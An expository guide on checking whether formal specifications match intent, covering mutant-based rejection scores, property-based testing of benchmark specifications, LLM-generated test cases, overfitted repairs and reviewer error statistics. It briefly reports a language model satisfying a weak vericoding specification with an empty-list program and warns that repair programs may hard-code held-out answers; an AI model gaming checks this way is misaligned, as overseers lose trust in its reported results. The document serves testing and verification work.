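AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks now include natural language test Q&A generation* (2025) claims "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses" but gives no data or method. "Up to" describes the best result, not a typical one. The figure doesn't show how many incorrect responses the service approves, since a checker that approved every response would detect 100% of the correct ones. It also doesn't show whether a policy matches what the company wants.

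Independent studies such as Wang and colleagues' work on contest problems tested other systems, so they neither support nor contradict this claim. A company can get more relevant evidence by writing answers about its own policy that contain known errors and counting how many the service marks "invalid".

### Two scores for a specification

A program can run every draft of a specification on the cases that reviewers have already judged. Let A be the set of cases they want allowed and F the set they want forbidden. Two scores summarise the result:

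- acceptance score = (cases in A that the specification allows) ÷ (all cases in A)
- rejection score = (cases in F that the specification forbids) ÷ (all cases in F)

A low acceptance score means that the specification is too strong, and a low rejection score means that it is too weak. A team should report both scores rather than their average, because a specification that allows everything (100% acceptance, 0% rejection) and one that forbids everything (0% acceptance, 100% rejection) would both average 50% despite being useless.

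The sorting example shows how a weak specification can have a perfect acceptance score. For the input 3, 1, 2, the right output is 1, 2, 3. Small changes to that output produce 13 wrong outputs, called mutants. The table shows how many mutants each of three draft specifications rejects. Draft 1 requires only that the output never decrease. Draft 2 also requires every input item to occur in the output. Draft 3 requires the output to be a rearrangement of the input that never decreases.

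| Change to 1, 2, 3 | Mutants | Draft 1 rejects | Draft 2 rejects | Draft 3 rejects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add 1 to one item | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Subtract 1 from one item | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Delete one item | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Insert a 0 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| **Rejection score** | 13 | 23% | 92% | 100% |

All three drafts accept the right output for any input, so no number of correct cases could distinguish them. Draft 1 also accepts 10 of the 13 mutants.

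Draft 2 scores 92%, but the one mutant it accepts (0, 1, 2, 3) shows that it lets a program add items that were never in the input, which is a serious fault. The accepted mutants are therefore more informative than the score. Draft 2 would have scored 100% without the four insertions, so the mutants should include several kinds of change.

Another faulty specification would have been exposed by deleting an item from a correct output, but not by adding a new one. *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), which tests models on writing programs together with proofs of correctness, includes a task to sort a list and remove duplicates. The specification requires the output to be in order and to contain an item if and only if the item is in the input and occurs exactly once in the output. An item missing from the output occurs there zero times, so the condition never requires it to be present. A language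 model found that a program returning an empty list satisfies this specification.

### Testing published specifications

Property-based testing is an automatic way to look for such faults. A program generates many inputs or outputs and reports any that violate a stated property. Developers normally use it to test programs, but Feng and Sergey (2026), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Property-Based Testing for Validating Formal Specifications*, apply it to specifications. For an input i with intended output o, they check three properties of the precondition P and postcondition Q:

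| Property | In logic | What a failure means |
|---|---|---|
| The specification covers the input | P(i) | the test does not apply, or P is too strong |
| It accepts the intended output | Q(i, o) | Q is too strong |
| It rejects every other output | for every o′ ≠ o, not Q(i, o′) | Q is too weak |

The first two properties each need only one evaluation. For the third, the program tries many other outputs, and one accepted output is enough to show that the property fails. Random outputs are rarely close enough to a right answer to be useful, so the program makes small changes to the intended output, such as flipping true to false, adding 1 to a number or inserting a list item.

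Feng and Sergey tried their method on VERINA and CLEVER, two published collections of programming tasks with Lean specifications. It flagged 13 of the 188 specifications they tested from VERINA and 18 of 104 from CLEVER as too weak, about 10% in total. The maintainers of both collections acknowledged the problems. The CLEVER sample contained only the specifications that a script could convert to the required format, so its rate may not hold for the whole collection. The method also finds only the faults that its generated outputs expose.

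In one VERINA task, a function must find the last position of an item in a sorted list and return −1 if the item is absent. The specification has one clause for results of 0 or more and another for −1, but nothing restricts results below −1, so a function could return −2 for any list and still satisfy the specification. A CLEVER task converts a number to binary and puts "db" at each end, so 0 becomes "db0db". The specification also accepts "db/db", because Lean's subtraction of natural numbers stops at 0, so the slash counts as the digit 0. Random strings would almost never begin and end with "db", but changing one character of the right answer soon produces "db/db".

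Proving that a specification gives the right verdict on a test case would be more reliable than sampling, but Feng and Sergey estimate that a budget for dozens of such proofs in Dafny would barely cover three or four in Lean. These proofs also can't show that the team chose the right test cases.

The third property doesn't suit every task. If a function may return any route between two cities, the specification should accept several outputs for the same input, so the test will flag a correct specification. The team can show the extra output to a reviewer and ask whether it should be possible. If the reviewer says yes, the team adds the output as another case that the specification must accept.

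The choice of test cases also affects what this method finds. Feng, Kurin and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier*, use the same three checks in LeetProof, where a language model drafts a specification and about ten test cases. One draft was for a function that reports whether a list is sorted, allowing for rotation (as in 4, 1, 2, 3). It required only that the list have this property when the answer is "true", so a program that always returns "false" would pass. The test case 1, 2, 3 exposed the error, because the right answer is "true" and the draft also accepts "false". If every test list had lacked the property, the draft would have rejected the wrong answer, "true", each time and received a rejection score of 100%.

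### When the verdict itself needs a proof

The scores assume that a program can decide whether a specification allows a given case, which isn't always possible. Yang and colleagues had this problem with specifications written in the proof assistant Rocq for 164 Python exercises, so they had a language model try to prove that each specification allows a given case, with up to three attempts per proof.

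The exercises had about 756 correct cases each, taken from an existing test collection, and 10 wrong ones. The wrong cases came from changing an operator in the reference program and keeping an input for which the changed program gave a different output. The next table shows how many specifications passed each stage. Gemini 3 Pro Preview attempted all the proofs.

| Author of the specifications | Compiled | Accepted the first correct case | Accepted all correct cases | Also passed the wrong cases |
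|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 128 | 100 | 46 | 46 |
| GPT-5 | 110 | 76 | 25 | 25 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 98 | 74 | 24 | 24 |
| GPT-4o | 24 | 20 | 7 | 7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 32 | 25 | 3 | 3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 13 | 7 | 2 | 2 |

A successful proof establishes that the specification accepts the case, but a failed attempt may mean only that the model couldn't find a proof. Gemini completed all the proofs for the experts' specifications only 30% of the time, but it completed the proof for the first correct case 76% of the time. Even if each proof attempt had an independent 99.9% chance of success, a correct specification would pass all 756 attempts only about 47% of the time.

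The last two columns are identical, so the wrong cases eliminated no specifications. Yang and colleagues take this as a sign of precise specifications, and attribute it partly to varied tests and partly to simple exercises. The variety of the tests is a doubtful explanation, because even a specification that allows every output would pass all the correct cases.

Another possible explanation is the way they tested the wrong cases. For each case, the model first judged whether the specification accepted it, and attempted a proof only if it judged that it did, so a specification passed if the model missed its weakness. The 10 wrong cases per exercise also may not have been enough to expose every weakness.

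A team testing a specification against judged examples should record each case as accepted, rejected or undecided. Counting undecided cases as failures makes the specification look worse than it is, while leaving them out can make it look better. Where possible, it also helps to write specifications that a computer can evaluate. Gemini completed far fewer proofs when Yang and colleagues banned recursive functions, which Rocq can execute, from the experts' specifications.

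### Tests written before the specification

A language model can also write test cases from the English requirement before anyone writes a specification. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (Cunha and Macedo, 2025) tested this with 43 requirements for four small Alloy models, including a social network and a system for university courses. For each requirement, Cunha and Macedo asked GPT-5 for equal numbers of allowed and forbidden cases, and checked them against a reference specification.

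With several examples in the prompt, 247 of 258 cases (96%) were valid. Only 79% were valid with one example and 46% with none, mostly because GPT-5 made mistakes in Alloy's syntax.

Cunha and Macedo then tested whether the cases could detect real mistakes, using a large collection of wrong specifications that students had written for the same requirements.

| Cases of each kind | Requirements included | Average share of wrong specifications missed |
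|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41 | 38.1% |
| 2 | 34 | 17.0% |
| 3 | 36 | 9.9% |
| 4 | 35 | 7.5% |
| 5 | 35 | 6.4% |

Most of the improvement comes from the second and third cases of each kind. Even with five of each, the tests caught every wrong specification for only five requirements. The figures are also somewhat optimistic, because they leave out any requirement for which GPT-5 wrote an invalid case, and those requirements may be harder.

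The course system's requirement that only students may enrol in courses shows how tests can miss a mistake. A person can be a student, a professor, both or neither. GPT-5 wrote the first two cases below, and the most common wrong specification, "no professor is enrolled", passes both. The last two cases would have exposed the mistake.

| Enrolled person | Requirement | "No professor is enrolled" |
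|---|---|---|
| student only | allows | allows |
| professor only | forbids | forbids |
| both | allows | **forbids** |
| neither | forbids | **allows** |

### Checking a specification while a model writes it

A team can also use test cases during drafting, so that a model doesn't build on an early mistake. *Expecto* (Lee and Heo, 2026) describes a system that writes a specification from the top down. A language model first writes the main rule using named parts that it describes only in English, then formalises each part in turn. After every step, a solver checks whether the unfinished specification could still accept the known correct cases.

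In Expecto's main example, a program must decide whether one bomb can clear all the walls in a grid, where a bomb at row x and column y destroys every wall in that row and column. One correct case is a single-cell grid containing a wall, with a bomb at (1, 1). Suppose the model writes that rows and columns start at 0, so the only valid position in this grid is (0, 0). The model hasn't yet defined what it means to clear all the walls, so the solver may give that part any meaning. But no meaning makes the specification accept the case, because (1, 1) is already invalid. Expecto detects the error at this point and sends the case back to the model.

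Lee and Heo report that, on programming exercises, Expecto produced 1.2 to 2.8 times as many correct specifications as the methods they compared it with. They gave it three correct cases per exercise and no wrong ones, because users seldom have wrong examples. During drafting, Expecto can therefore detect a specification that is too strong or trivial, but it has no specific wrong outputs to test the specification against.

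They did use wrong cases for the final evaluation, making five per input by shuffling outputs between inputs. A specification counted as rejecting wrong outputs if it rejected more than half of them. The threshold is low because some shuffled outputs may be correct, especially when the only possible answers are "yes" and "no". But a specification could accept almost half of the wrong cases and still count as correct. Shuffled outputs also tend to be further from the right answer than mutants, so they are often easier to reject.

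### Repairs that fit only the listed examples

Lee and Heo warn that a specification may match every case it was checked against and still be wrong on others. The risk grows when a program repairs a specification until its tests pass, as AWS's refinement workflow does.

Suppose a reviewer of the faulty parental-leave rule has approved leave for a full-time employee with 12 months of tenure and rejected it for one with 3 months. Each of these additions to the rule agrees with both judgments:

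- Repair A: nobody with exactly 3 months of tenure gets leave.
- Repair B: nobody with less than 12 months of tenure gets leave.
- Repair C: only full-time employees with at least 12 months of tenure get leave.

| Case | Company's intent | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Used for the repair* | | | | |
| Full-time, 12 months, gets leave | allow | allows | allows | allows |
| Full-time, 3 months, gets leave | forbid | forbids | forbids | forbids |
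| *Held out* | | | | |
| Full-time, 11 months, gets leave | forbid | **allows** | forbids | forbids |
| Part-time, 30 months, gets leave | forbid | **allows** | **allows** | forbids |

Held-out cases are cases that reviewers have judged but the person or program making the repair has not seen. They show that A fixes only the rejected example and that B fixes only half the problem. A random choice could yield mostly easy cases, so the team should hold back some near each threshold and some for each condition. The team can find these cases with the queries for satisfying, violating and boundary examples.

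A held-out case can provide this independent check only once. If repair B fails on the part-time employee and the team passes that case to the repair program, the next version may just hard-code the answer to that case. The team then needs a new case of the same kind, such as a part-time employee with 20 months. With AWS's workflow, a team can hold out some tests by writing them in advance and adding them to the policy only after the refinement finishes.

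Reading the repair can also help, because a number in the rule that appears in a test case but not in the source document, like the 3 in repair A, is a strong sign of memorisation. The reviewer's reason is useful to whoever makes the repair. For example, "Leave requires 12 months" rules out repair A, which a thumbs-down alone would not do.

### Repairs that undo earlier approvals

A repair can resolve the newest objection but break an example that reviewers approved earlier. If a model adds the rule "only full-time employees with more than 12 months of tenure get leave", the rule excludes the employee with 3 months, but also the approved employee with exactly 12.

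Adding a constraint can make a specification reject examples that reviewers approved, but it can't make it accept examples they rejected. Removing a constraint can only do the reverse, and rewriting a rule may do both. The team should therefore recheck every earlier judgment after each change, as PICK does when it writes new candidates. This takes none of the reviewers' time, because a program compares their recorded answers with the new verdicts.

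If an old judgment now fails, the repair may be wrong, two reviewers may have given incompatible answers, or the company may have changed its rules since the earlier judgment. Somebody with authority over the requirement should resolve the conflict. If the team withdraws the old judgment, it should record why, to discourage people from deleting tests just because they fail.

A repair may also add a variable. If the company starts to record breaks in service, old cases will have no value for this variable, and the new rule's verdict may depend on it. For simple cases, the team can fill in "no break", but a reviewer should look again at any case where a break could change the verdict.

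Old judgments cover only the cases people have judged, so a person still has to review the repair for changes to other cases. A reviewer who sees only the old and new formulas may not notice what has changed. Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis*, tested a tool that describes the requests an access policy allows in readable form. It calculates the exact set of allowed requests, has a language model write a simpler description, and rejects that description if it differs too much from the exact set. In their user study, the tool raised people's accuracy in reviewing policy changes from 39% to 93% on the hardest part of the task. The gain on easier parts may be smaller, but the low starting accuracy suggests that approval from someone who sees only the rules is weak evidence that a change is correct. Showing reviewers a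 few cases that the old and new versions treat differently would also help.

### Tests with the wrong answer

When a specification and a test disagree, either may be wrong. Over three runs in Cunha and Macedo's study, GPT-5 wrote 14 cases that had valid syntax and met the earlier requirements but contradicted the reference specification. Nine concerned the requirement that a professor cannot teach colleagues. GPT-5 took "colleagues" to mean all other professors, while the reference specification counts only professors who teach a course together. Many students had made the same mistake. Using these cases to repair a correct specification would have made it wrong.

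GPT-5 misread "colleagues" in all three runs, so a majority vote among its answers would have confirmed the error. A different model might give a different answer and draw attention to the problem, but it might also misread the word the same way, as the students did.

Labels can also be wrong when a program supplies them. Teams often compute the expected outputs by running a reference program, and Feng and Sergey found a fault in one of CLEVER's reference programs. It should have returned the largest number seen so far at each point in a list, but it started from 0, so for a list beginning with −5 it gave 0 instead of −5. Anyone who trusted its outputs would have judged the correct specification to be faulty.

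When a specification conflicts with a test, someone who knows the intent should therefore resolve the conflict before anyone changes either. For "colleagues", that person needs to see only one case, in which a professor teaches another professor she shares no course with, and say whether it should be possible.

If a specification and its tests share a misreading, reviewing only the cases where they disagree will not reveal it. This is a particular risk when one model writes both. Reviewers should also judge some cases where the specification and tests agree, without seeing the label, starting with those whose verdict depends on a word with more than one reasonable meaning.

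## Deciding how much confidence the approved examples justify

Suppose reviewers have judged 20 examples and the specification matches their judgment every time. Whether the team can stop checking depends largely on how it chose the examples.

### What a random sample shows

Let e be the fraction of cases on which the specification and the intent disagree. One random example misses the disagreement with probability 1 − e, so n independent random examples all miss it with probability (1 − e)ⁿ.

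| Fraction in disagreement (e) | Chance that 20 examples all miss it | Chance that 100 examples all miss it | Examples needed for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12% | under 0.01% | 29 |
| 5% | 36% | 0.6% | 59 |
| 1% | 82% | 37% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 98% | 90% | 2,995 |

Twenty approved examples are fair evidence against an error that affects one case in ten, but very weak evidence against one that affects one case in a hundred. Judging 299 examples at ten seconds each takes about 50 minutes, which may be worthwhile for an important access policy.

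The calculation also works backwards. Medical researchers use a "rule of three": if none of n patients had a given side effect, the upper 95% confidence limit on its risk is about 3/n. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends the rule for samples of more than 30, and warns that detecting no side effects doesn't prove there are none. For a specification, 60 random examples without a disagreement give a limit of about 5%. If the true fraction of examples that disagree were higher than 5%, a sample of 60 would contain no disagreements less than 5% of the time.

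According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, researchers can also apply the rule to subgroups, such as patients of one age or sex. The limits are much weaker for subgroups because they are smaller. If only six of the 60 examples concern part-time employees, the exact limit for that subgroup is 39%.

The probability that the specification is right also depends on how likely it was to be right before the review, so none of these figures gives it alone. *Estimating the probability of failure when testing reveals no failures* (Miller, Morell and colleagues, 1992) gives formulas that combine test results with such prior assumptions. Suppose half of a model's drafts match the intent and the other half each disagree with it on 1% of cases. After 20 approved random examples, the probability that a draft is right is 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.82), or 55%. After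 299, it is 95%. The starting figure of one half may be too high, since fewer than half of the well-formed specifications in Wang and colleagues' study were faithful.

#### Where the random cases come from

The value of e depends on the source of the examples. Past requests or personnel records are a natural choice, but they contain only what happened. If a company has never given parental leave to an unqualified employee, no sample from its records will show that the faulty "implies" rule allows it.

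The team can avoid the problem by drawing only the inputs from the records and asking reviewers about every possible output for each one. For parental leave, reviewers would see each sampled employee twice, once getting leave and once refused. If 10% of employees are unqualified, the rule is wrong for 10% of the inputs, and there is a 12% chance that a random sample of 20 employees includes no unqualified ones and so misses the error.

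Ordinary records also contain few of the inputs that do the most harm, such as requests from an attacker. A limit based on ordinary requests doesn't apply to these harmful inputs, so they need their own examples.

#### After a repair

If a random example exposes an error and the team repairs the specification, it needs a new sample, just as it needs new held-out cases after using the old ones for a repair. Each new version also adds a chance that a bad specification will pass by luck. Angluin (1988), in *Queries and Concept Learning*, shows how to choose the size of each new sample so that the total risk of accepting a bad version stays below a chosen limit. One way is to allow half of the total risk for the first version, a quarter for the second, and so on. For e = 1% and a total risk of 5%, the first version needs 368 approved examples, the second 437 and the third 505.

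### Why the formula excludes examples chosen by a solver

The formula (1 − e)ⁿ applies when each example has the same chance of exposing the disagreement, whatever the other examples are. A solver's examples don't meet this condition, so the real chance of missing the disagreement can be lower or higher than the formula gives.

Suppose an access policy mistakenly opens every file to badge number 000000. That is one badge number in a million, so the team would need to test about three million random numbers for a 95% chance of including it. A solver could find it with one query, by searching for a badge that belongs to no employee but opens the payroll file. Unlike a random sample, a proof from the solver that no such badge exists would cover every badge.

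But a solver given a less specific query may return 299 variations of one small case. Reviewers could approve all of them even if the specification is wrong about most other cases. A team should therefore count random and solver-chosen examples separately and use only the random ones to estimate e.

### When a few examples are enough

Examples chosen by a solver can justify confidence in another way. Each judgment eliminates some of the rules the company might have meant. If the number of possible rules is limited, a few judgments may leave only one.

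#### Membership and equivalence queries

Angluin studies how a learner can identify an unknown set by asking questions about it. In a review, the unknown set is the intent. Two of her question types matter most here:

- A membership query presents one case and asks whether it belongs to the set. This is the reviewer's question, "Should this be possible?"
- An equivalence query presents a whole candidate and asks whether it is the right set. If it isn't, the answer includes a counterexample, which is a case that belongs to only one of the two sets.

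In Angluin's poker example, the unknown set contains every pair of hands in which the first hand beats the second. A learner might propose the description "the first hand contains two or three cards of equal value". A pair of twos against a pair of jacks is a counterexample, because it fits the description but the twos lose.

One equivalence query would complete a review if somebody could answer it reliably. Angluin thinks it may be unreasonable to expect an expert to do this and suggests judging random cases instead, which leads to the formula above. The capture-the-flag experiment supports her doubt, since participants often misjudged whole specifications.

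Membership queries are easier to answer, but the learner may need many of them. If the intent could be any single string of n binary digits, the learner may have to ask about 2ⁿ − 1 strings, which is more than a million when n is 20.

#### Thresholds

Restricting the possible rules can greatly reduce the number of questions. Suppose everyone agrees that leave requires at least k whole months of tenure, but they don't agree on the value of k. If a reviewer says 11 months is too short and 12 is enough, k must be 12.

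*A Computational Teaching Theory for Bayesian Learners* (Zhu, 2012) compares three ways of learning a threshold. With n random examples, the error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n. If the learner chooses each example based on earlier answers, the error shrinks as 1/2ⁿ. If someone who knows the threshold chooses the examples, two are enough. A team therefore needs only two boundary cases, one on each side of the threshold, to confirm it in a draft.

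This works only if the rule is a single threshold. If employees with more than 60 months belong to a different scheme, the answers for 11 and 12 months are still correct but the draft is wrong. So the team needs to check the assumption separately, for example by asking "Can a longer tenure ever count against someone?"

#### The teaching dimension

Goldman and Kearns (1992), in *On the Complexity of Teaching*, generalise this idea. Let C be a class of possible rules and c one rule in it. A teaching sequence for c is a set of cases with their right answers that fits c and no other rule in C. The teaching dimension of C is the length of the shortest teaching sequence for whichever rule needs the most examples:

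TD(C) = max over c in C of (length of the shortest teaching sequence for c).

In a review, c is the draft and C is the set of rules the company might have meant. Suppose the reviewers answer correctly and the intended rule is in C. If their answers match the draft on one of its teaching sequences, the draft is exactly what the company meant.

| Possible rules | Examples needed |
|---|---|
| Require r conditions from a list of n | r + 1, or n if all n are required |
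| Set a minimum and a maximum for each of d whole-number quantities | 2 + 2d |
| Allow every case, or every case except one | the number of possible rules minus 1 |

If a company can require any combination of five conditions for parental leave, there are 2⁵ = 32 possible rules. The draft requires full-time work and 12 months of tenure, and three examples are enough to confirm it.

| Full-time | At least 12 months | Permanent contract | Works at head office | Manager approves | Draft's answer |
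|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | no | no | no | leave |
| no | yes | no | no | no | no leave |
| yes | no | no | no | no | no leave |

If the reviewer agrees that the first employee should get leave, the three conditions that employee lacks cannot be requirements. The other two employees each lack one more condition, either full-time work or tenure, so refusing them leave shows that both are required.

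Ranges work similarly. If a courier accepts parcels of 2 to 20 kg and 10 to 60 cm, the team shows one parcel at both minimums and another at both maximums. It then shows four more, each just outside a different limit, so six examples confirm the rule.

The last row of the first table shows that confirming a draft can require judging every possible case. Suppose a draft lets all 1,000 employees open a file, but the company may have meant to exclude one of them. The team must judge all 1,000 cases to confirm that nobody should be excluded, because anyone they leave out might be the exception. If the draft does name an exception, judging that one case confirms it.

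Alternative ways to qualify cause a similar problem. Goldman and Kearns note that a teacher can use examples to show each alternative but cannot show that there are no others, so the learner has to know how many there are. Reviewers should therefore also answer general questions such as "Is there any other way to qualify?" and "Does anyone have special treatment?", since the examples justify only as much confidence as the answers do.

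### When reviewers make mistakes

The calculations so far assume that reviewers always answer correctly. Suppose instead that each reviewer has a 20% chance of approving a case that the specification wrongly allows. If the team investigates every objection, the error goes unnoticed only when every reviewer approves the case.

| Reviewers | Independent mistakes | Partly shared mistakes | Fully shared mistakes |
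|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 11.1% | 20% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 10.1% | 20% |

The "partly shared" column assumes a 10% chance that everyone has the same misunderstanding and approves the case. Otherwise, each reviewer independently has an 11.1% chance of approving it. The probability that three reviewers all approve it is therefore 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.111³, or about 10.1%. Adding more reviewers can't bring this below 10%.

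Majority voting loses much of the benefit of having three reviewers. Even if they make mistakes independently, at least two of them approve the wrong case 10.4% of the time. If one objection is enough to start an investigation, the wrong case passes only when all three approve it, which happens 0.8% of the time.

Reviewers' mistakes also increase the number of random examples a team needs. If reviewers recognise a fraction d of the disagreements they see, the chance of missing all of them becomes (1 − e × d)ⁿ. With e = 1% and d = 80%, the team needs 373 examples instead of 299 for a 95% chance of noticing a disagreement. This assumes that reviewers' mistakes are independent from one example to the next. If reviewers misunderstand the same word that the specification gets wrong, they may approve every example, however many they see.

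#### Evidence that reviewers miss the same faults

Schneider, Tsai and Martin (1992), in *An experimental study of fault detection in user requirements documents*, planted faults in a requirements document for a railway control system and gave it to nine teams. Kantorowitz, Guttman and Arzi, in *The Performance of the N-Fold Requirement Inspection Method*, report that a single team found 35% of the faults on average and all nine together found 78%.

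If each team had an independent 35% chance of finding each fault, nine teams should have found 98%. *Improving Software Reliability in Nuclear Power Plants via Diversity* (2025) attributes the shortfall to the students' nearly identical training and methods. The faults may also have differed in difficulty, which would lower the total even if the teams shared no misunderstanding. In one of Kantorowitz and colleagues' own experiments, all seven teams missed the same three of the 18 planted faults. Under either explanation, adding similar reviewers gives diminishing returns.

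More knowledgeable reviewers did better. On the requirements for a costume shop, seven teams of final-year students together found 83% of the planted faults, while eight teams of first-year students found 62%.

The nuclear-power study tested two ways of making reviewers less alike. Each of 23 students looked for faults alone, and the researchers then grouped them into imaginary teams and combined their results. Mixing students of computing and electrical engineering made no significant difference, but it did help to mix students who used a checklist with students who built a model of the requirements and examined how it behaved in different scenarios.

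All the students had the same training in reviewing requirements, so the study doesn't show that a personnel manager and a lawyer would miss the same errors. It does suggest giving reviewers different tasks, such as having one judge examples while another compares the specification with the staff handbook.

### Measuring detection with deliberate faults

A team can estimate how many errors its reviewers catch by including cases from specifications that it has made wrong on purpose.

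1. Make several faulty versions of the specification, for example by moving a threshold, deleting a clause or replacing "if and only if" with "implies".
2. Have a solver find a case on which each faulty version disagrees with the current one.
3. Ask somebody who knows the intent, but isn't one of the reviewers, to confirm the right answer. The current version could be the wrong one.
4. Mix these cases with the ordinary examples, in the same format.
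5. Count how often the reviewers' answers contradict the faulty versions.
6. Afterwards, tell the reviewers which cases came from faulty versions, and label these cases in the record.

If reviewers catch eight of ten planted faults and also find four real ones, the simplest estimate is that there were five real faults and one remains. Kantorowitz and colleagues note that this reasoning depends on how well the planted faults represent real ones. With only ten planted faults, the result is also compatible with a true detection rate anywhere from 44% to 97%, so the total number of real faults could be anywhere from four to nine. The estimate also leaves out any fault that the examples could not have exposed.

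#### Lessons from medical and airport screening

Two other professions have tested this practice in daily work. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with known cancers and 50 without to a hospital's routine screening over nine months. Fourteen radiologists examined them without knowing which ones the researchers had added, and missed 30% of the cancers. When six of the radiologists later examined all 100 mammograms in one session, where half the cases had cancer, they missed only 12% of them.

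The radiologists knew that the later session was a study, so the two conditions differed in more than the frequency of cancer. A laboratory experiment described in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* supports the explanation that people miss more targets when targets are rare. Participants missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when a hundredth did.

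A review with many planted faults may therefore overestimate how well people detect faults in ordinary reviews. A team that reviews specifications regularly can instead plant one or two faults per review and combine the results over time. These studies involved searching images, so the effect may be weaker when people judge cases one by one. Still, it seems sensible to balance the examples so that "no" is the right answer about as often as "yes", because reviewers may stop looking carefully if nearly every answer is "yes".

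Airports insert pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real luggage. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) found that screeners at one European airport detected 88% of these pictures. At many airports, screeners who score too low must retrain and pass a test before they return to work.

But 51 screeners rated 600 of the images and judged that 34% either had visible flaws, such as a weapon that seemed to pass through another object, or showed something unrealistic, such as a gun on top of a small purse. Screeners may recognise such images as artificial, which makes the 88% less informative. Planted faults in a specification have the same weakness if their cases look different from the others, so the same program should generate and display all the cases.

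### What single examples cannot show

Some errors remain hidden even if reviewers correctly judge every example the tools can produce. Each of these errors needs a different kind of check.

#### A concept without a variable

A specification can only distinguish cases that differ in at least one of its variables. In the parental-leave rule, the employee who left after eight months and returned for six may have the same variable values as one who worked 14 continuous months. If so, and the company wants to treat them differently, no rule that uses only the existing variables can be right. Angluin's methods do not solve this problem, because she assumes that the learner's language can express the target.

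The complementary check starts from real cases instead of generated ones. Reviewers describe some difficult past decisions in their own words, and the team tries to express each one using the specification's variables. If two cases have identical values but different right answers, a variable is missing. The team can also show reviewers the list of variables and ask what other facts could change a decision.

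#### A requirement nobody wrote

The costume-shop document in Kantorowitz and colleagues' experiments did not require the system to update the stock after issuing an invoice. A reviewer may notice a gap like this if an example happens to show an invoice with unchanged stock, but nothing in the specification will lead a solver to produce that example.

People are also unlikely to look for gaps unless someone asks them to. In one experiment, the instructor forgot to tell students to look for missing information and functions. The students found so few of these faults that the researchers discarded the experiment.

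The team can go through the source documents sentence by sentence and identify the clause in the specification that covers each one. This won't find requirements missing from both the documents and the specification. To find those, the team can check records of past incidents and complaints, and ask each group of people the system affects what must never happen to them.

#### Properties that compare several traces

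Some requirements are about how traces relate to each other. Suppose an employee's medical condition is secret, but a shared calendar shows colleagues whether the employee is available.

| | Medical condition (secret) | Entries by the employee | Calendar (public) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trace 1 | no | none | available |
| Trace 2 | yes | none | away |

A reviewer could reasonably approve either trace, since people can be available or away for many reasons. Together they reveal a leak, because the only difference that could have changed the calendar is the medical condition. For a system whose behaviour depends only on its inputs, the requirement is that any two traces with the same public inputs also have the same public outputs, whatever the secrets are:

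for all traces t and u: if public inputs(t) = public inputs(u), then public outputs(t) = public outputs(u).

Researchers call such a requirement a hyperproperty. To check it, the team can run two copies of the system in a model checker, with the same public inputs but possibly different secrets, and search for a difference in the public outputs. Reviewers should see both runs of any counterexample together, with the question "May a colleague be able to tell these two situations apart?" Checking requirements about fairness between two applicants also involves comparing pairs of runs.

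#### Cases beyond the size limit

A solver that searched only cases with up to six people cannot rule out errors that first appear with seven, even if such errors are unlikely under the small-scope hypothesis.

A proof can cover every size. For example, the team could state that no employee approves their own request and have a verifier prove that the specification implies this for any number of employees. Reviewers must also check this statement, but it is usually much simpler than the whole specification. If a proof is too difficult, the team can raise the size limit until the solver becomes too slow, and evaluate the specification on a few of the largest real cases.

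### What a review record should contain

The record should let someone who took no part in the review decide whether the evidence is sufficient. A total such as "85 examples approved" is not enough, because the strength of that evidence depends on how the team chose the examples and who judged them. The table shows an invented record for the repaired parental-leave rule.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
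| Specification | version 4, with the exact file and the handbook section it formalises |
| Authority | the personnel director decides what the company intends |
| Automatic checks | all five sanity checks switched on; no alarms, no time-outs |
| System check | the leave program passes; traces show that the rule applies to both qualified and unqualified employees |
| Random examples | 60 employees from the current staff list, each shown with leave and without; no disagreements, so the 95% limit is about 5% of employees |
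| Solver-chosen examples | 5 cases, with the query for each; no disagreements; not part of the 5% limit |
| Assumptions about possible errors | tenure matters only through a minimum; there is no other way to qualify; confirmed by the personnel director |
| Reviewers | a personnel manager and a payroll officer, working separately and without seeing the specification's verdicts |
| Answers | every first answer with its reason, any later change, and all "unsure" answers |
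| Planted faults | 10 cases from faulty versions; reviewers caught 9 |
| Earlier versions | the error in each version, its repair, and the result of rerunning all earlier judgments |
| Size limit | none for the rule itself, which concerns one employee at a time |
| Not covered | whether the system reveals the reason for someone's leave |
| Open question | whether earlier periods of employment count towards tenure; the personnel director will decide before release |

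The entries for gaps and open questions matter as much as the successful results. In this record, the answer to the open question about earlier employment could change the rule for every employee who has left and returned, and none of the 65 approved examples would show the change.

Before filing the record, the team can give it to a colleague who was not involved. The colleague picks a few approved examples, runs them against the recorded version and tries to explain why the team chose them. If the colleague can't do this, the record is missing something a later auditor will also need.
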